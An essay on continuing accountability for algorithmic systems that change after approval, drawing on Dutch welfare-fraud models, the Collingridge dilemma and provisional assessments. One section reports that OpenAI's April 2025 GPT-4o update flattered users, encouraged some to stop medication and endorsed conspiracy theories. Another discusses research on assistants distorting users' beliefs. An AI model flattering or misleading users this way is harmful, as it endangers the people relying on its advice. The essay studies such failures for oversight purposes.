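# Ongoing accountability for algorithmic systems that change

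## Accountability, and how systems change after approval

An algorithmic system is a model or a set of rules together with its data, its settings, its interface, the people who operate it and the procedure they follow when using its output. Banks use such systems to decide on loans, employers to sift job applicants, and public authorities to choose which benefit claims an official should check more closely. The definition is this wide because a score of 0.6 affects someone only when a procedure attaches a consequence to it, such as a letter, a home visit or a delayed payment. Dolata, Feuerriegel and Schwabe (2021), in *A Sociotechnical View of Algorithmic Fairness*, reviewed 310 articles and argued that a system's outcomes depend on how its technical and social parts influence each other.

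Many of the cases that made people want to hold these systems to account come from welfare administration. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) recounts that Michigan falsely accused 40,000 people of unemployment fraud. In the Netherlands, the national government used an algorithm to draw up risk profiles, and officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefits fraud. The government resigned over the affair in 2021.

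Organisations often examine a system before switching it on, and some authority then approves it. That approval is a judgement about one version of the system, with particular settings, used on a particular population. Any of these can change afterwards, so a judgement that was sound when it was made can become false.

### What accountability means

In everyday use, "accountability" can mean many things, from openness to general decency in office. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines it more narrowly, as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and defend what it did, the forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences as a result of that judgement. Much of the later writing on algorithms has adopted this definition. Bovens had European Union institutions in mind, but the definition is not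 specific to them.

Scholars disagree about whether the last element, consequences, is necessary. Some consider reporting and debate enough. Bovens insists that consequences must be possible, because that possibility separates being held to account from volunteering information. Consequences need not be fines, and bad publicity also counts. An ombudsman often has no power to punish but still secures redress, and an audit office may expose waste and leave it to parliament to press the minister.

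Transparency alone is therefore not enough for accountability, since an organisation can publish documents that no particular body is responsible for scrutinising. Consultation is not enough either, as a case in Amsterdam shows. From 2019 the city developed Smart Check, a model for identifying welfare applications likely to contain errors, and in autumn 2021 it took the plan to its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefit recipients and their advocates. According to the Pulitzer Center, the members' criticism led the city to drop age and other variables from the model. In March 2022 the committee wrote that the city should discontinue the experiment, but the city carried on. The committee had a say in the design but could not impose consequences on the city for its answers, so it was not a forum in Bovens's terms.

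The elected city council was one such forum, although officials told it about the project only in March 2023, the month they had planned to start the live pilot. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot that November after poor results. He later told councillors that he would have found a biased algorithm very hard to justify and that some parties would rightly have criticised him. The prospect of being judged was enough to influence his decision, as Bovens would expect, because actors anticipate what a forum will think and adjust beforehand.

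*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (2022) takes from Bovens four things that any accountability scheme for algorithms must specify: who is accountable, for what, to whom, and under which circumstances. For example, when a city buys a model to select benefit applications for extra checks, the company that built the model and controls changes to it is the provider. The city is the deployer, because it uses the scores to decide whose papers an officer reviews. The affected people are the applicants and the partners and children who live on the same payment. The forum might be the city council, a court, a data protection authority or an ombudsman.

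An actor usually answers to several forums at once, each with its own criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes. A forum also faces the problem of many hands. The provider wrote the model, a purchasing team accepted the contract, a manager chose the cut-off score and an officer sent the letter, and each can blame the others.

Scholars disagree about what role affected people should have. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* includes people harmed by blameworthy conduct in the forum itself. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, treat the public as a third party with the power to challenge the forum, because a regulator that depends on companies to carry out its oversight tends to drift towards their priorities. An applicant can demand an explanation from the city under the first view, and can also take the regulator to court for accepting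 a bad explanation under the second. The two views are compatible, and a city's applicants would benefit from having both powers. Metcalf and colleagues add an easy test: talk of a system's accountability is not meaningful if affected people have no formal way to demand changes to it.

### How the approved system becomes a different one

Suppose the city council approves the purchase in January, based on an impact assessment (a written judgement of the system's likely effects on people). By the following January, the provider has probably retrained the model on newer cases. Rotterdam, the closest real parallel, retrained its model every year. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consultancy Accenture to rank its welfare recipients, and sent about 1,000 of them a year to investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, obtained the model file, source code and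 training data. The city said it had changed the selection of variables four times. Only 70 per cent of the variables were the same in the 2017–2018 and 2020–2021 models. The journalists tested the last version and cautioned that earlier ones might have given different results, so their findings may not fully apply to somebody the city investigated in 2018.

A system's settings can change without any retraining. Smart Check sent an application for investigation if its score exceeded 0.56, while Rotterdam ranked everyone and selected those with the highest scores. With a fixed cut-off, the number of people investigated rises and falls with the scores, whereas a ranking keeps the number constant and changes only who is selected. A manager can alter either rule in an afternoon. Adding a filter can also change who is investigated. If the city exempts everyone it checked last year but keeps the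 same quota, it will check more people with lower scores.

The provider may also replace the model while keeping the same product name and screen. Staff might not notice, and the council's assessment would then describe a model that is no longer in use.

Sometimes the applicants change while the model stays the same. Age had more weight than any other variable in Rotterdam's scores, but Lighthouse Reports found only 52 people under 27 in the training data, where a representative sample would have included about 880. If a large employer closed and many young people applied for help, their scores would be based on data from very few people their age.

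Amsterdam's welfare fraud model shows how much a system's results in live use can differ from its results in testing. The city measured fairness by the share of everyone in a group whom the model wrongly flagged (false positives divided by group size). According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the first model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The city reweighted the training data, and the gap nearly disappeared. In the Dutch government's algorithm register, the city listed equal treatment among the advantages of the new approach and promised to decide after the pilot whether the method was better for residents.

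Then, between June and August 2023, Smart Check scored live applications, nearly 1,600 over the whole pilot. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also flagged too many people overall. Lighthouse Reports says this was probably because the cut-off was too low, since more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers had been flagging about 7 per cent of people. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, and it would be rash to attribute it to a change in the applicants. Smart Check had passed a bias test on one set of applications, but that result did not hold for the next set.

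The way staff use a system can also change. In the first weeks, an officer may read each flagged file sceptically before writing to the applicant. A year later, with a heavy caseload and a model that has seemed right often enough, the same officer may send the letter based on the score. More people then face a demand for bank statements, although the code is unchanged. Staff habits can also affect the scores directly. The 315 inputs to Rotterdam's model included caseworkers' comments, and Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have a comment in fields such as "attitude", which slightly raised the score of one profile it tested. If the welfare office had told its staff to write fuller notes, the scores would have changed.

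In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum distinguished three kinds of bias. A system can take over bias from society, or bias can come from technical constraints. The third kind, "emergent bias", arises in use, some time after the design is finished, because knowledge, the population or its values have changed. One of their examples is a cash machine with lengthy written instructions in a neighbourhood where most people cannot read. No test before launch can measure emergent bias, because the conditions that produce it do not exist yet.

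### Feedback

The system's decisions can also change the system, because they shape the data used to retrain it. The city has some information *x* about every application, from which the system computes a score *f(x)*. The city checks an application only if *f(x)* is at or above a cut-off *τ*, so it has the result of a check, *y*, only for those applications.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply from each of two districts, and one application in ten contains an error in both. The model happens to send 200 applications from the northern district for checking and 50 from the southern one. If errors are equally common in checked and unchecked applications, officers find 20 in the north and 5 in the south. If the provider then retrains the model on all 2,000 applications and treats the unchecked ones as free of errors, the error rate will appear to be 2 per cent in the north and 0.5 per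 cent in the south. The new model will give northern applicants higher scores, the city will check more of them, and the apparent gap will grow.

Leaving out the unchecked applications removes that illusion but creates another problem, because the new model then learns only from people the old one flagged. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) studies the equivalent problem for lenders and schools, which learn outcomes only for the people they accept, and finds that retraining on those people alone can optimize for the wrong objective. "Performative" refers to a further feedback loop, in which a model can change the population it makes predictions about. For instance, once benefit advisers work out which answers trigger a check, their clients will fill in the form differently.

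Rotterdam drew its training data from three sources: random samples, themed investigations of particular groups, and the model's own selections. About half the people in that data had broken a rule, compared with roughly 21 per cent in a random sample of recipients. Lighthouse Reports points out that such a mixture can mislead even if officials are not prejudiced. If anonymous tips uncover more fraud than themed investigations do, and more of the tips concern women, the model will associate women with fraud.

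Checking some applications at random is the obvious remedy, but it has drawbacks. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) describes how insurers commonly investigate the claims with the highest predicted risk and never those with the lowest, which uses what they already know but teaches them nothing about new kinds of fraud. An insurer that uses some of its investigations on low-scoring claims will catch less fraud this year. In a welfare office, random checks also delay payments to people who have given no cause for suspicion. The random sample helps only if whoever retrains the model can tell which cases were chosen at random.

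### The Collingridge dilemma

The idea that a technology's effects appear late is much older than machine learning. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. In a technology's early stages, when it can be controlled, "not enough can be known about its ..." to warrant controlling it; by the time the consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* reproduces a longer version of the sentence, which adds that control is "not rarely impossible".

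Software updates ease the second half of the dilemma, the difficulty of control, mainly for the provider. Rebuilding a motorway takes years, whereas a provider can replace a model overnight for every customer it has. *Social Control of Technological Risks* separates knowledge of a risk from the legal, political and managerial capacity to act on it, and in the case of the benefits model the provider holds most of that capacity. The city cannot edit the model, and by the third year it may have moved its old screening staff to other posts, so that even switching the model off is slow. A regulator needs legal powers and evidence, and an applicant can contest only one decision at a time. For all of them, control is still as difficult as Collingridge described. Updates also make the first half of the dilemma worse for them, because whatever they have learned about the system's effects concerns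 the version they observed.

Amsterdam could stop Smart Check within about three months of the pilot. It had developed the model in house, for an estimated €500,000 plus €35,000 for a contract with the consultancy Deloitte, so it didn't need a supplier's consent. It could also go back to its caseworkers' procedure, although the city's own analysis had found that caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Stopping would have been harder for a city that had bought its model and had no caseworkers left.

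The dilemma tends to hold, but not always. *Social Control of Technological Risks* cites civil aviation, where a limited number of competent operators, standard designs and several layers of protection have kept people safe despite imperfect knowledge. It finds control harder where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, and a benefits model carries that kind of risk. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge advised preferring technologies whose errors people can correct, keeping other options open and managing entrenchment. The city could follow this advice by keeping some trained screeners and insisting on a contract that lets it refuse or reverse an update.

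### From one approval to a continuing duty

A single approval before launch is poorly suited to systems that change, and it is doubtful whether it counts as accountability at all. Bovens treats accountability as retrospective, meaning that the actor answers for what it has done. A council that votes in January can question the forecasts in the impact assessment, but it cannot judge the city's conduct because the city has not yet used the model on anybody. The vote gives the city permission to use the model, but unless the city is obliged to come back, it never has to answer for how it did so.

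Continuing accountability takes more resources, even in years when nothing goes wrong. The provider has to tell the city what it changed and when, and the city has to keep records that tie each decision to the version and settings that produced it. People outside both organisations need enough access to measure the system's behaviour again, and applicants need a place to report problems to someone who will compare their reports. The city should have to reassess the system on fixed dates, after particular events, or when measurements cross set thresholds, so that a review does not depend on its willingness to hear bad news. A forum must be able to call the provider and the city back, question them, and order the system corrected or stopped, with redress for people whom an earlier version wrongly selected.

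## Why no single party knows a system's effects

Usually no single party knows what a benefits model does to people. A council that calls the provider and the city back for questioning therefore can't rely only on the one that understands the model best.

A system's effects on a person depend on the model, the procedure around it and the person's circumstances. Different parties observe these three factors, and all three change. Each party therefore knows only part of the effects, and what it knows goes out of date.

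### How model, procedure and circumstances combine

Suppose the model wrongly flags 60 of 1,000 applicants, and 20 of those 60 have no savings. The harm depends on whether the city keeps paying while an officer checks the papers, even though the model and its error rate stay the same. If the city keeps paying, all 60 people lose some time and have some worry. If it withholds payment until the officer has finished, the 20 without savings may miss their rent.

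Now suppose the provider improves the model so that it wrongly flags only 30 people, none of whom have savings. The error rate has halved, but under the stricter payment rule more people may miss their rent than before. The parties therefore can't each measure their own share of the harm and add up the results. Someone has to know which people were wrongly flagged, which payment rule applied to them and what their household finances were.

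Providers retrain models, managers move cut-offs, and people's circumstances change, and any of these can happen without the others. After a steep rise in rents, for example, a two-week delay that most households used to manage may put many of them into arrears.

Different parties observe different things because of contracts, privacy law and staffing. The division isn't inevitable, and a city could reduce it by sharing its records, but the argument holds for as long as the division remains.

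### What each party can observe

In the benefits example, the division looks roughly like this.

| Party | Can observe | Cannot observe | Knowledge goes out of date when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Code, training data, test results, differences between versions | What officers do with a score, what a check costs a household | The city changes its cut-off or procedure |
| City (deployer) | Scores, letters, results of checks, complaints | Errors in applications it never checked, the reasons for a change in the model | The provider replaces the model, or applicants' lives change |
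| Auditor | Scores for chosen test cases, differences between groups, any records it obtains | Everyday use outside the test, harms it did not think to measure | Anything changes after the audit |
| Applicant | Their own letter, the demands of the check, the cost of a delay | The score, the cut-off, how other applicants fared | A later version scores their next application |

The provider knows more than anyone about what changed between two versions. But if its contract entitles it only to the data it needs for scoring, not to the results of the checks, it can't calculate the model's error rate in live use.

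The city has those results, though they are often scattered among an appeals team, a complaints desk and the officers' own files. Its records can also be misleading. If someone gives up after being told to provide three months of bank statements, the city may record the application as withdrawn, just as it would if the person had found a job.

Auditors are best placed to compare groups because they can choose the cases. *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing* (2026) says that researchers often audit generative AI by simulating a use with prompts and evaluating the outputs, and argues that such audits can miss harms that come from how people interact with a personalised tool. Similarly, an auditor who submits 500 invented benefits applications will learn how the model scores them, but not that an adviser at a community centre has been telling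 clients to leave a field blank.

The applicant may know that the suspicious deposit was a loan from a sister, and that the delay led to an eviction notice. Nobody else knows either fact until the applicant reports it. But the applicant may not know that a model was involved.

John Dewey, the American pragmatist, described this kind of division in the 1920s when he observed that a shoe's wearer can best tell where it hurts, while the shoemaker may know better how to fix it. Dewey thought that experts who become a separate class lose touch with the needs they serve, and he wanted governments to treat policies as hypotheses that could be revised once people had seen the consequences. *The Epistemology of Democracy* (Anderson, 2006) takes up Dewey's view of democracy as a way to pool information from people with different experiences. Its case study is of community forestry groups in South Asia,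 which limited their ability to learn by suppressing women's participation.

Donna Haraway, a feminist theorist of science, used the term "situated knowledge" for the idea that everyone sees from a particular position and no one has a neutral view of everything. Haraway thought the accounts of less powerful people needed critical examination too. An applicant's explanation of why the model flagged them is therefore evidence to check, just as the provider's is.

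### Mapping a Dutch welfare tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) shows some of this division in a Dutch city. It examines Avola, a tool that caseworkers use when they decide whether someone qualifies for welfare benefits. Avola is a business rule engine, which applies written rules, here taken from benefits law, to an applicant's data. An outside contractor, Bizzomate, developed the tool, legal experts check the rules, and the caseworker makes the final decision.

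The researchers drew a preliminary map of the system, mainly from the city's public algorithm register, and asked people to correct it. The eight participants were four municipal employees, two members of the municipal ombudsman's staff and two people from civil society organisations. Six of them did the mapping in two three-hour workshops, one for municipal staff and one for ombudsman and civil society staff. They worked alone on the map and an 11-question worksheet, then compared notes within their group.

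Municipal staff mostly added political bodies. They said that the city's aldermen commission both Avola and the register, and rely on their own staff's reports about the risk assessments when deciding whether to approve a system.

The civil society staff were more concerned with evidence and redress. They added complaint routes that the register had left out, such as the data protection authority and the civil courts. They also asked who had carried out the risk assessments, whether the city had done them once or several times, and whether they still applied to the version of Avola in use.

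The ombudsman's staff added the least, probably because they doubted that a map of components suited their work. They added youth support organisations and counsellors that citizens could turn to. One staff member noted that the meeting between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map, and also said that a check against government records could fail because the records were out of date.

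de Troya and colleagues used these contributions to work out how Avola could cause harm. In one scenario, outdated records produce a wrong recommendation, a caseworker who trusts the software accepts it, and an eligible person gets no benefits. In another, staff handle complaints one by one and nobody notices that several have the same cause. The city's fundamental rights assessment makes the second scenario easy to believe. It recorded that the city did not track error metrics, and dismissed errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Without a count, the city had no good basis for calling them marginal.

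The scenarios are hypothetical, however, and the researchers found no evidence in the assessment that Avola had violated anyone's fundamental rights. They also did not compare the groups' maps with what one well-briefed expert could have produced. Neither citizens subject to Avola nor its developers took part, so the study lacked the people with the most direct knowledge of its consequences and code. The study is reasonable evidence that people in different positions notice different gaps in how a city governs a system, but much weaker evidence of what Avola does to applicants.

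### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had far better access to its own system than anyone in the Avola workshops had to theirs, and it still misjudged an update. In April 2025 it changed GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily.

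OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's checks before release. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared sets of questions, generally looked good. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users to compare their reactions, and those users seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, and OpenAI trusted the positive results over the testers' impressions.

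People soon complained online. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) recount in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that the model encouraged users to stop taking their medication and endorsed conspiracy theories, and that some users found it worse at quantitative tasks. Others invented strange prompts to see how far the flattery would go. In a post on OpenAI's community forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a user complained of "absurd, unearned praise" and asked when users would be able to understand how the model changed from day to day.

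OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday, after looking at early usage, internal signals and user feedback, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives along with a user's messages. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

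Some of OpenAI's testers had been uneasy about the model before the public saw it, and users in the A/B test had approved of it, so the problem was not simply known to users and unknown to the company. The update had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably amplified the shift because such ratings sometimes favour agreeable answers. A rating records whether someone liked an answer when they read it, whereas a post about advice to stop taking medication shows what could happen if the reader followed the answer.

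Users could not identify the training signals or restore the old model. OpenAI could do both, but it had not fully recognised how many people were now asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen less of a year earlier. Flattery is more dangerous when somebody is deciding whether to take their medicine than when they are choosing an essay title. This change in use made the same fault more serious, and a test designed around the older uses could easily have missed the added danger.

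### Users who investigate systems themselves

The complaints about GPT-4o are part of a wider practice that Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) call "everyday algorithm auditing", in which people detect, understand and question harmful behaviour in systems they use day to day. Their paper, *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*, collects 15 cases and examines four closely.

In September 2020 a Twitter user posted a picture of himself beside a Black colleague, and the site's automatic preview showed only the user. He swapped the sides of the picture and got the same result. Another user put the politicians Mitch McConnell and Barack Obama at opposite ends of a long image, and the preview showed McConnell whichever end he was on. When someone suggested that McConnell's red tie might be the reason, users exchanged the ties, and the preview still showed McConnell. Twitter had tested the software for bias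 before using it. After the users' tests, the company said it would rely less on machine learning for cropping and give people more control.

Formal testing can miss problems because testers use the system differently from other people or lack the background to recognise a mistake. Shen and colleagues cite a product team that spent many months reducing gender and racial bias in image-captioning software. The team learned only after release that the software labelled mosques and synagogues as churches. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) refers to behavioural studies of why users often find harms that expert-led audits miss, and *Whose Knowledge Counts?* (2026) cites similar work on communities and culturally specific harms.

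These cases show that users sometimes find what experts miss, but not how often, because Shen and colleagues began with prominent cases they already knew and searched the news and social media for more. Problems that users overlooked would not be in the collection. Public attention is also unreliable. In January 2019, well before the dispute over race, someone pointed out that Twitter had cropped two women's heads out of a picture but kept two men's heads in. Few people joined in, and little came of it. Dai and colleagues note that social media suits faults that are widespread and make for an entertaining post, which is one reason they propose structured reporting schemes. A fault that affects 40 benefit claimants with irregular wages is unlikely to get much attention on social media.

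### Can the provider work it out alone?

Everyday auditing looks less necessary if the provider can examine everything its users do, which has become feasible for chat assistants. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, uses to study conversations without having people read them. A model extracts features of each conversation, such as its topic, and leaves out private details. The software then groups similar conversations, discards groups with too few accounts, and has a model write a title and summary for each remaining group. On 19,476 synthetic conversations with known topics, Clio recovered the categories with 94 per cent accuracy. An example run on 100,000 conversations cost $48.81.

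Clio has revealed problems that no individual user could have found. In one case, many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated scheme, and Anthropic removed them. Clio also revealed that Anthropic's other safeguards were flagging harmless statistics from Dungeons & Dragons games and often failing to flag translations of sexually explicit text.

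Provider analysis can also find risks that users don't notice, or that they even like. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations for signs that the assistant might distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgements for them, or take over decisions that ought to reflect their own values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got more approval than average, so anyone relying on complaints alone would probably have missed them.

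The objection is partly right, because a provider may know more than everyone else put together when the evidence is in the conversations. But it knows much less about what people do afterwards. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because users' values and actions are often not visible in a transcript. They found some people who had sent a message written by the assistant and later told it that they regretted doing so, but they could not detect people who regretted a message and never mentioned it. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), which proposes similar detection, cautions that a detected risk factor is not evidence of harm to any individual user.

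Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They add that Clio is not useful for finding rare events and cannot prove that a behaviour is absent. Their published results also exclude business customers, which would normally include a city. Even a party with the data cannot always identify the cause of a change. Sharma and colleagues found that risky conversations became more common in user feedback after May 2025, but could not tell whether the models, the users or the mix of people giving feedback had changed.

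The company that sells the benefits model is less able than Anthropic to learn about its system's effects, because applicants never talk to the model. The model receives a row of data and returns a score, and the company can't find out about the eviction notice from those rows, however well it analyses them.

### What affected people cannot tell

An applicant sees only their own case. They cannot tell from a single letter whether the model flags single parents more often than other people, or whether the letter came from the model, a random check or an anonymous tip. Even sincere and widespread suspicion is not enough to answer these questions, as two cases from Shen and colleagues show.

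From around 2011, many small business owners came to believe that the review site Yelp hid their favourable reviews after they declined to buy advertising. They compared experiences on Yelp's forums, attracted a lot of publicity and went to court, but never proved that the filter was biased. Users of the hotel site Booking.com noticed that even if a guest gave a hotel the lowest mark in every category, the site calculated a score of 2.5 out of 10. Their complaint was correct but received little publicity. The company later lowered the minimum to 1 and let guests choose the overall score themselves.

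Much of the difference comes from what the users could test. A Booking.com guest could enter a set of ratings and see the result at once, and a Twitter user could post the same picture twice with one detail changed. Business owners on Yelp could not switch their advertising on and off while keeping everything else about their reviews the same. A benefit applicant is in a similar but worse position, because submitting a second application with a false age just to test the system would be fraud.

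This seriously weakens any argument that relies on affected people to discover bias, especially for systems like the benefits model. Their knowledge is still needed to work out what a mistake does to them, which records are wrong and which harms an auditor should measure. But usually only someone with data on many cases can tell whether one group suffers more mistakes than another.

### Knowledge and the right to decide

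Even if applicants know something that nobody else does, it does not follow that they should vote on the model. *Epistemic Democracy and Its Critics* reports two criticisms of arguments that defend democracy on the grounds that it pools knowledge. One is that there is no empirical basis for believing that it improves decisions. The other is that, even if it does, there is no reason to give the improvement any normative weight.

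The second criticism is right that knowing something relevant to a decision does not entitle a person to make it, but it goes too far if it means that better decisions count for nothing. A witness to a road accident may know what the judge most needs to hear, but still has no right to deliver the verdict. Whether Amsterdam was wrong to continue with Smart Check against its Participation Council's advice depends on who should have had authority over the project, which facts about who knew what do not establish.

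Because no single party knows a system's effects, a forum has reason to hear applicants and to distrust a city that has not asked them. Giving applicants a say in decisions requires another premise, for example that people who depend on a public authority for their income should have some control over how it treats them. That premise is plausible, but it needs its own justification.

Hearing from people may also depend, in practice, on giving them influence. If applicants report problems for a year and nothing changes, some will probably stop reporting, and the city will know less.

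### How strong a claim remains

One person can sometimes understand a system's effects. Suppose a city uses no predictive model and checks every application that arrives without a payslip. A good auditor could read that rule in a minute, go through a year's files, interview 40 applicants, and then understand the effects about as well as anyone needs to. The auditor's knowledge would still have come from several parties, through the city's records and the applicants' accounts.

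The auditor's knowledge can also go out of date. If officers later began to accept bank statements instead of payslips, or more applicants took casual work and had no payslips to send, the auditor would not find out unless somebody reported it or the city commissioned another audit. An occasional audit and a working complaints desk may be enough when the rule is stable and its harms are easy to put right. A model that the provider retrains every few months needs to be checked more often.

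Simplicity removes only the uncertainty about the model. Avola applies written rules that an expert with access could read, but they would not show whether the government's records on an applicant were current, or whether a busy caseworker felt able to overrule the recommendation. The city had not counted the errors, so the auditor would have had to start by counting them.

Based on these cases, a provider, city or auditor that claims to know how a system is affecting people now should be able to explain what it learned from the other parties, when it learned it, and which version and procedure the information was about. If it can't, the council has good reason to treat the claim as a guess about part of the system. The cases don't show that combining everyone's knowledge leads to better decisions, because none of them compares a city or company that did so with one that didn't.

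## Provisional assessments repeated with affected people

A provisional assessment lists the assumptions behind the decision to use a system, the findings that would overturn them, and a date for revising them. A city can write one even if its knowledge of its benefits model is incomplete and some months out of date. Applicants and front-line officers help with the revision.

### Where the idea comes from

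Collingridge responded to the dilemma by favouring decisions that people can correct. A decision is easy to correct if somebody would soon notice a mistake, the mistake would do little damage in the meantime, and fixing it would be quick and cheap. By that standard, a city that keeps paying applicants during a check has made a more correctable decision than one that withholds payment, even if both use the same model.

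This advice doesn't specify who should look for the mistakes, and later writers gave different answers. Technology assessment started in the 1970s as scientific advice to policymakers about the harms a technology might do, and in countries such as Denmark and the Netherlands it later became more of a continuing dialogue. In constructive technology assessment, users and other groups join the developers in that dialogue while engineers are still designing the product. IEAI, an AI ethics institute at the Technical University of Munich, has combined this approach with mini-publics, small groups of residents who study and discuss a question, to examine how cities use AI. *Making the invisible visible* points out that technology assessment rests on a belief that a more pluralistic process produces better outcomes, and that practitioners seldom acknowledge this. The belief may well be right, but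 it needs evidence.

*Social Impact Statements* (Shneiderman and Rose, 1995), a computer science paper, sets out the clearest division of roles. It adapts the environmental impact statement to government computer systems. The design team writes the statement early enough to affect the budget and requirements. A review panel, such as a state legislature or a regulator, then holds public hearings where citizens' groups can raise concerns and suggest alternatives. The panel then decides whether to ask for changes, and it enforces the statement once the organisation has adopted it.

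Shneiderman and Rose were helping to redesign the information system of Maryland's Department of Juvenile Justice, which about 600 workers used to process 50,000 referrals a year. The department's own executives, rather than an outside panel, were to review and enforce the designs. The project planned questionnaires, interviews and design reviews for the staff who used the system. The young people and their families counted as "secondary stakeholders", although the records would influence how the department treated them.

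Palm and Hansson (2006), in *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)*, came closer to repeated review. They proposed a continuous dialogue instead of a single evaluation, guided by a checklist of nine ethical issues, but the dialogue is with technology developers. If the benefits model were assessed this way, assessors would question the provider for years but might never consult an applicant.

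*Beyond checklists* (Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, 2015) criticised the checklist for looking only for adverse effects, applying fixed principles although technologies can change what people value, and neglecting differences between places and users. One of its examples is remote healthcare, where nurses who cannot see a patient are less able to judge them by their appearance, an advantage that a search for harms would miss. For a benefits model, neglecting local differences is probably the most serious problem, because a list drawn up in advance is unlikely to mention advisers who tell clients to leave a field blank. Still, asking the same nine questions every year makes the answers comparable, so a city could keep the list and leave room for new items.

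Kuhlmann, Stegmaier and Konrad (2019), in *The tentative governance of emerging science and technology*, call the general approach tentative governance. Public and private bodies design their interventions to be "prudent and preliminary rather than assertive and persistent", with room to probe and learn. They mention policymakers, industry and civil society organisations as the parties who try to govern, so a welfare applicant would take part through an organisation, if at all. They also found that tentative governance usually needs some definitive rules beside it. A city might leave its cut-off score open to revision but treat a ban on using nationality as settled.

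Lyall and Tait (2019), in *Beyond the limits to governance*, were less hopeful about participation. Drawing on the life sciences, they warned that consultation can weaken accountability when interested parties negotiate compromises outside elected institutions. It can also favour organised groups with strong opinions over ordinary citizens. They added that innovators want clear and stable rules, which a permanently provisional regime does not provide.

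The warning about unrepresentative participants is less of a concern for a benefits model than for genetically modified crops, because the city has a list of everyone who has applied and can invite people from it at random. The warning about accountability still applies fully, because a panel of applicants that quietly settled matters with the welfare department would leave the elected council with nothing to judge. Both the panel's advice and the department's reply therefore have to reach the council.

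### One assessment, step by step

The city begins by writing down the assumptions that must hold for the model to be worth using. Each should be specific enough to refute, such as "The model wrongly flags at most 60 of every 1,000 applicants" rather than "The model is fair." The assumptions should also cover officers and households, and the entry should name the version, cut-off and payment rule to which they apply.

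Then it chooses participants. It needs recent applicants, including some whom the model wrongly flagged, an officer who handles the files, an adviser from a community centre and someone from the provider who can explain what has changed. Inviting people at random reduces the risk of hearing only from confident people with free time, although those who accept will still differ from those who don't.

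According to *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, published on the city of Amsterdam's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, a citizen panel takes participants and organisers a substantial amount of time, and goes into depth with one group instead of engaging a broader public. Surveys reach more people but often give them little influence. A city could use a small panel for the difficult questions and a short survey to find out whether the panel's experiences are common. It should pay panel members for their work and make sure this doesn't reduce anyone's benefits.

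The participants and the city agree on measures and stopping conditions before they see any results. Otherwise the city can decide afterwards that whatever happened was acceptable. Applicants are well placed to say which consequences are serious, and an analyst can say how many cases are needed to detect them.

Critics' most damaging charge against provisional assessment is that organisations can use the label to deploy an untested system early and call it learning. An applicant asked for bank statements during a trial still has to find them. The best protection is to start the trial with a silent run, in which the model scores real applications but no officer sees the scores. The city can then let the scores affect a small number of people for a fixed period, which ends automatically unless the council renews the trial. Some applications should still go through the old procedure for comparison.

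Suppose the provider's January version scores 2,000 applications in three months, 400 of them from single parents. At the end of the three months, the invented city's entry might look like this.

| Assumption | Rule agreed beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model wrongly flags at most 60 in 1,000 applicants | Stop above 90 | 68 in 1,000 (136 of 2,000) |
| It wrongly flags single parents at most 1.25 times as often as others | Revise above 1.25, stop above 2 | 1.67 times (40 of 400, against 96 of 1,600) |
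| Nobody loses a payment because of a check | Suspend checks at the first lost payment until the city has fixed the cause | 3 households lost a payment |
| Officers open the file before they write to the applicant | Revise if more than 10 in 100 letters break the rule | 22 of 100 sampled letters |

The overall error rate is only slightly worse than the city assumed, so a report giving only that figure would have looked reassuring. But the agreed rules require the city to suspend the checks, find out why payments stopped, change the officers' procedure and ask the provider to explain the gap for single parents. The entry ends with that decision, the reasons for it, the panel's view and the date of the next assessment.

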